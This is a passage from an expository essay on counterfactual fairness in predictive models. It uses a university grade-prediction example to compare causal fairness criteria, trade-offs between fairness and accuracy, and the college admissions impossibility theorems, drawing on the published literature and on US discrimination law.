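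With the original definition, it is enough to add the condition that A has no causes in the model and each of its values has positive probability. We must again ignore noise values with probability zero. Suppose that changing A from a to a' would change a person's observations from w to w'. Fairness to this person means that any decision the policy might make on w' it might also make on w. Because nothing in the model causes A, there is a positive probability of a person with the same remaining noise whose actual attribute is a' and whose actual observations are w'. Fairness to that person implies the reverse, so the policy has the same possible decisions on w and w'. The new policy therefore makes the same choice on both, and the last step of the proof works.

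In the counterexample, that other person cannot exist, because nobody has A = 1 and B = 0. Positive probability also matters, because if A had no causes but was always 0, while B remained a fair coin, the coin-tossing policy would again be fair and optimal even though every optimal policy responds to A.

Race and gender both meet the condition in the grade example, because no arrow leads into either and the cohort includes students of each race and gender. The theorem therefore holds for both. The conclusion about gender would hold even without the condition, since it relies only on the easy half of the proof. The conclusion about race relies on the other half, which requires the condition, so the theorem would no longer guarantee it if an analyst added the parents' race to the diagram as a cause of the child's race.

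## Removing the high school, and whether its use is unfair

In the numerical model, no optimal predictor is counterfactually fair with respect to race, so a university that wants this kind of fairness has to change the task. Everitt and colleagues recommend withholding the high school from the predictor, which removes the response incentive on race, and there is none on gender.

### What the remedy costs

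Removing the high school lowers the best accuracy in the numerical model from 0.8 to 0.5, and every rule then achieves 0.5. One rule predicts 1 for every man and 0 for every woman. It is optimal and plainly unfair, even though gender has no response incentive.

Ordinary training could easily produce this rule. In a finite sample of past students, grades will rarely split exactly in half among either the men or the women. A model that fits the sample as well as possible predicts the more common grade for each gender, and these two grades will differ in about half of all samples.

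The university can avoid this by withholding gender too, or by using a stricter rule for choosing among optimal policies. The rule in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2023) accepts an optimal policy only if each variable the policy uses raises the attainable utility, given the other variables it uses, so it rules out guessing by gender.

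Race also has value of information once the school is withheld. Everitt and colleagues warn that a predictor may then use an unexpected correlation between race and the remaining inputs. For example, the university might later add the applicant's neighbourhood, which matches race for 90% of applicants and has no other connection to the school. Neighbourhood would then match school for 70% of applicants, and the best predictor would use it to reach an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Race would again have a response incentive, this time through an input that is useful only as a stand-in for race.

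### Predicting from what race did not cause

Kusner and colleagues propose keeping whatever part of the data the sensitive attribute did not cause. They describe three ways to do this, which rest on increasingly strong assumptions:

1. Use only observed variables that are not downstream of the attribute.
2. Assume a hidden cause, such as a student's knowledge, that is independent of the attribute, and estimate it from the data.
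3. Assume that each variable is a predictable part plus an error term, and use the error term.

When school quality varies by degree, the third method can preserve much of the accuracy lost by withholding it. Suppose quality is ten points higher on average for race 1 than for race 0, with a standard deviation of ten within each race. A student's grade equals the school's quality plus noise with a standard deviation of five. A predictor that uses the quality has a typical error (root mean squared) of 5 points. Withholding the quality raises the error to 12.2. If the university instead subtracts each racial group's average from the quality and predicts from the remainder, the error is 7.1. This predictor is counterfactually fair if each student's deviation from the group average would have been the same in the other group.

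The method requires race as an input, and if two applicants come from equally good schools, its prediction is ten points higher for the applicant of race 0. According to the legal review in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), a public university in the United States that did this would face heightened judicial scrutiny.

In the numerical model, the method leaves only information about whether noise flipped an applicant's school, which does not help predict the grade.

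Kusner and colleagues tried their approach on survey data from 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They wanted to predict first-year grades from the law school entrance exam (LSAT) and the earlier grade-point average (GPA). They believed that race and sex affected both, so the first method had no usable inputs. They trained four predictors on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

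| Predictor | What it uses | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, GPA, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT and GPA | 0.894 |
| Fair Add (third method) | What remains of LSAT and GPA after subtracting the values predicted from race and sex | 0.918 |
| Fair K (second method) | An estimate of the student's knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors' errors are 5% and 6% larger than the full predictor's. Kusner and colleagues give no error for a predictor that assigns everyone the same grade, so the comparison doesn't show how much useful information the fair predictors retain.

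The fairness check used the hidden-knowledge model, which was assumed to be true, to generate students with their original race and sex and with a changed race or sex. The full and unaware predictors gave different predictions when race changed, but nearly the same predictions when sex changed, because sex had little effect on the scores in the fitted model. The check cannot show whether knowledge is independent of race, because that independence is an assumption of the model.

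Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure how much removing each causal path from the sensitive attribute reduces a predictor's accuracy. On several real data sets, they find that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. The grade diagram has only one such path, so the entire loss comes from removing the high school.

### Whether the path through the school is unfair

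These drawbacks are worth accepting only if the original predictor was unfair. Carey and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that critics consider counterfactual fairness too strict when race affects a decision through a resolving variable. A resolving variable is one that the sensitive attribute influences in a way we accept as a legitimate basis for the decision. If the high school is a resolving variable, the original predictor is not unfair.

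Path-specific fairness makes the same kind of judgement about paths. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, write Π for the set of paths we consider unfair, and require

E[D_{Π,A,a'} | W] = E[D | W]

Here W is some or all of a person's recorded information. D is the actual decision, and D_{Π,A,a'} is what the decision would be if the attribute took the value a' along the paths in Π but kept its actual value along all others. In the college example, race affects educational opportunities, which affect a test score both through academic preparation and directly, for instance through access to test coaching. An admissions committee might accept the effect through preparation but reject the direct one.

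In the grade diagram, race affects the prediction only through the high school. Path-specific fairness is therefore equivalent to counterfactual fairness if we label that path unfair, and it imposes no constraint if we label it fair.

American discrimination law offers some help in deciding whether using the high school is unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded many Black employees and had little relation to job performance. It would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for success in the job. The grade example assumes that the school affects performance, which favours the predictor.

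Their account of redlining supports the opposite conclusion. A bank can discriminate by judging applicants only by neighbourhood and ignoring their income and credit history, even if its risk estimates are accurate on average for each neighbourhood. The grade predictor is similarly coarse. In the numerical model, one in ten pupils at school 0 receives a good education anyway, and 87.5% of those pupils earn a grade of 1, but the predictor gives all of them a 0. Giving the model more information about each applicant, such as an entrance test result, would address this complaint. But race would still have a response incentive even if the test measured education, because race affects education through the school.

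### Judging the objective instead of the path

An alternative to labelling paths is to ask what the decision-maker wants to know. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) took this approach to the Berkeley admissions dispute. Berkeley had admitted a larger share of male than female applicants because women applied to more competitive departments. Pearl argued that this was not discrimination, since gender influenced admission only through the choice of department.

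The 2019 analysis compares two imaginary universities that both want good students and both consider which department an applicant chose. One does so to fill each department with the right number of students. The other secretly wants fewer women and uses the choice of department to guess an applicant's gender. The path from gender through department to admission is the same at both, but knowing an applicant's gender could help only the university that wants fewer women, so value of information distinguishes the two cases. An outsider may not know a university's real aims, but the developers of a machine learning system know what they are training it to maximise.

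In 2020 Carey and colleagues combined this idea with response incentives in a test under which a task has an incentive for unfairness only if a sensitive attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. Using this test, they found no incentive for unfairness in the car-accident predictor. The original grade predictor also passes, because race has a response incentive but no value of information, so by this test the university did not need to withhold the high school. After the university withholds it, race has value of information but no response incentive, and the new predictor passes as well.

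Everitt and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2021. They treated a response incentive on race as sufficient for incentivised unfairness, and value of information as a separate early warning sign.

The best argument for the combined test is that race adds nothing to the original prediction once the school is known. The university would choose the same rule even if race did not influence schooling.

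The 2021 verdict instead accounts for the effects race has already had on the applicant. Kusner and colleagues imagine a loan applicant whose race makes default more likely because employers are prejudiced. Under their definition, even a perfect forecast of default is an unfair basis for the loan decision, since it passes on a disadvantage the applicant could not control. For the same reason, even if a university knew every applicant's future grade, it could not fairly use that knowledge. Anyone who finds that conclusion too strong will probably think the schooling is unjust rather than the prediction.

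The combined test also fails in some cases. The accident predictor passes it, although that model gains its accuracy from skewed records. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, an employer wants to avoid hiring people likely to take parental leave and guesses who they are from the age and gender on their applications. This employer would also pass, because future leave does not affect the application. Leave therefore has no response incentive, even though knowing who will take it would be valuable to the employer, and every policy based on the application is counterfactually fair with respect to leave.

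Jørgensen and colleagues suggest a different test, in which the designers first choose essential features. These are features that would be legitimate grounds for a decision even if strongly correlated with the sensitive attribute. The objective is fair if the attribute would have no value of information once the essential features were known. If education is the essential feature, the grade predictor passes because race adds no information about grades once education is known. If a driver's true number of accidents is the essential feature, the accident predictor fails because race still helps to predict how many are recorded. The test separates the two cases only after someone has made an ethical judgement about which features are essential.

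### Gaps that a predictor adds

Even if we accept the racial gap in actual grades, a predictor can produce a wider gap in predicted grades. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) calls this introduced unfairness and measures it by comparing the two gaps.

In the numerical model, 65% of race 1 and 35% of race 0 earn a grade of 1, a gap of 30 percentage points. The best predictor predicts a 1 for 75% of race 1 and 25% of race 0, a gap of 50 points. The extra 20 points come from the scoring rule, which rewards only exact matches. If the university scored fractional predictions by squared error, the best predictions would be 0.8 for school 1 and 0.2 for school 0, and the gap between the groups' average predictions would again be 30 points.

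Ashurst and colleagues prove that when a scoring rule makes the expected outcome the best prediction, as squared error does, a diagram allows optimal predictors to widen the gap only if the attribute could have value of information. That half of the combined test therefore has a practical meaning, since an optimal grade predictor with squared error cannot exaggerate the average difference between the races. But this protection does not extend to decisions based on the predictions. If the university admits everyone with a prediction above 0.5, the gap between the groups is 50 points again.

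Their work also shows that a path that seems fair can carry bias. In one example, human reviewers value degrees in mathematics and statistics equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men hold 80% of the mathematics degrees and women 80% of the statistics degrees. A model whose only input is the degree learns to give mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4, so the path through the degree carries the reviewers' bias. Similarly, if university markers were biased against race 0, a grade predictor would predict lower grades for everyone from the schools that race 0 attends. The grade diagram excludes this possibility because it has no arrow from race to grade.

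Real data give some reason to doubt that omission. *Towards Equity and Algorithmic Fairness in Student Grade Prediction* (Jiang and Pardos, 2021) predicted course grades from the records of 82,309 Berkeley undergraduates. Of the strategies it compared, adding race as an input was the most accurate overall but also the most unfair, as measured by differences in the model's performance between racial groups. Race evidently carried information that the other inputs did not. However, the students were already enrolled and the model used their course records, so the result does not show whether adding race would help a model that already used an applicant's high school.

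### The college admissions theorems

Nilforoshan and colleagues object to causal fairness because of its effects on who gets admitted. In their model, a college can admit a fixed share of applicants. Its decision-makers all want more graduates, and they either want more students from a disadvantaged racial group or are neutral about it. The theorems cover five definitions of fairness:

- **Counterfactual equalized odds:** admission rates are equal across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.
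- **Conditional principal fairness:** admission rates are equal across races among applicants who share certain characteristics and would have the same outcomes if admitted and if rejected.
- **Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness:** changing an applicant's race does not change the chance of admission, either at all or along the chosen paths.
- **Counterfactual predictive parity:** among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted is equal across races.

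For all of these except predictive parity, they prove that the same problem arises in almost every possible population. For any policy that satisfies the definition, there is another that admits no more students in total and that every decision-maker prefers. The proof assumes that the decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within each racial group and on who is worth admitting at all, and that applicants' expected value to the college varies continuously. Predictive parity can avoid the problem in general, but not in some common cases where the disadvantaged group has a lower average graduation rate.

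In a simulation of 100,000 applicants, the best policy under each of the five definitions produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than another available policy. Counterfactual fairness did especially badly because it required the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their test score.

A second theorem explains this lottery. Suppose there are finitely many possible applicant records, all with positive probability, and let Z be a part of the record that race does not affect. Suppose also that if an applicant's race were different, they would have some chance of having any record in that racial group with the same Z. Then a policy that is path-specifically fair given the whole record can depend only on Z. In the simulated college, the record contains only race and a test score that race affects, so Z is empty and everyone has the same chance of admission. If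 the record also included age, and race did not affect age, the college could base its decisions only on age.

The same thing can happen in the grade example, in the variant where school follows race for half the applicants, if the predictor is given race as well as school. An applicant of race 0 at school 1 would have gone there whatever their race, as would an applicant of race 1 at school 0, so a fair rule must treat both races alike at each school. But an applicant of race 0 at school 0 would have had a 2/3 chance of attending school 1 if their race had been different. The chance of a high prediction at school 0 must therefore equal a weighted average of the chances at both schools, which is possible only if the two chances are equal.

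Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that a college can avoid the lottery if changing race shifts everyone's test score by the same amount, because it can then fairly use a different threshold for each group. They expect such uniform effects to be rare in practice, but the cohort with a ten-point difference in school quality has one.

Silva defends counterfactual fairness by separating predictions from decisions, and concedes that the 2017 paper sometimes blurred the two. He holds that the criterion limits what a prediction may use, and that a college can then pursue other aims, such as a minimum intake from a certain background, when it makes offers. He also argues that institutions should share the risk of admitting students whose circumstances make failure more likely, for example by making it easy to transfer to another programme.

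This reply answers the complaint about diversity better than the one about preparation. A college can add a diversity target to any set of predictions, but it can't recover information about preparation that the predictions leave out. If the grade predictor gives everyone the same score, the admissions office can rank applicants only by looking at their schools itself, and then race affects the decision again.

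### Whether race can be a cause

These arguments all assume that it makes sense to intervene on race. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that this assumption has long been doubted because nobody has specified what changing a person's race would involve. Some researchers avoid the problem by changing only how a decision-maker perceives race, for instance by altering the name on a job application. Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race can be shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if making them all together is not.

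In the grade example, whether the original predictor is fair depends on which of these readings we use. Changing the name on an application would not change the applicant's high school or predicted grade, so the predictor would be fair. It would be unfair only if the intervention came early enough to affect where the child goes to school. An analyst who doubts that race can be changed could replace it in the diagram with something more definite, such as whether landlords in a certain district turned the family away.
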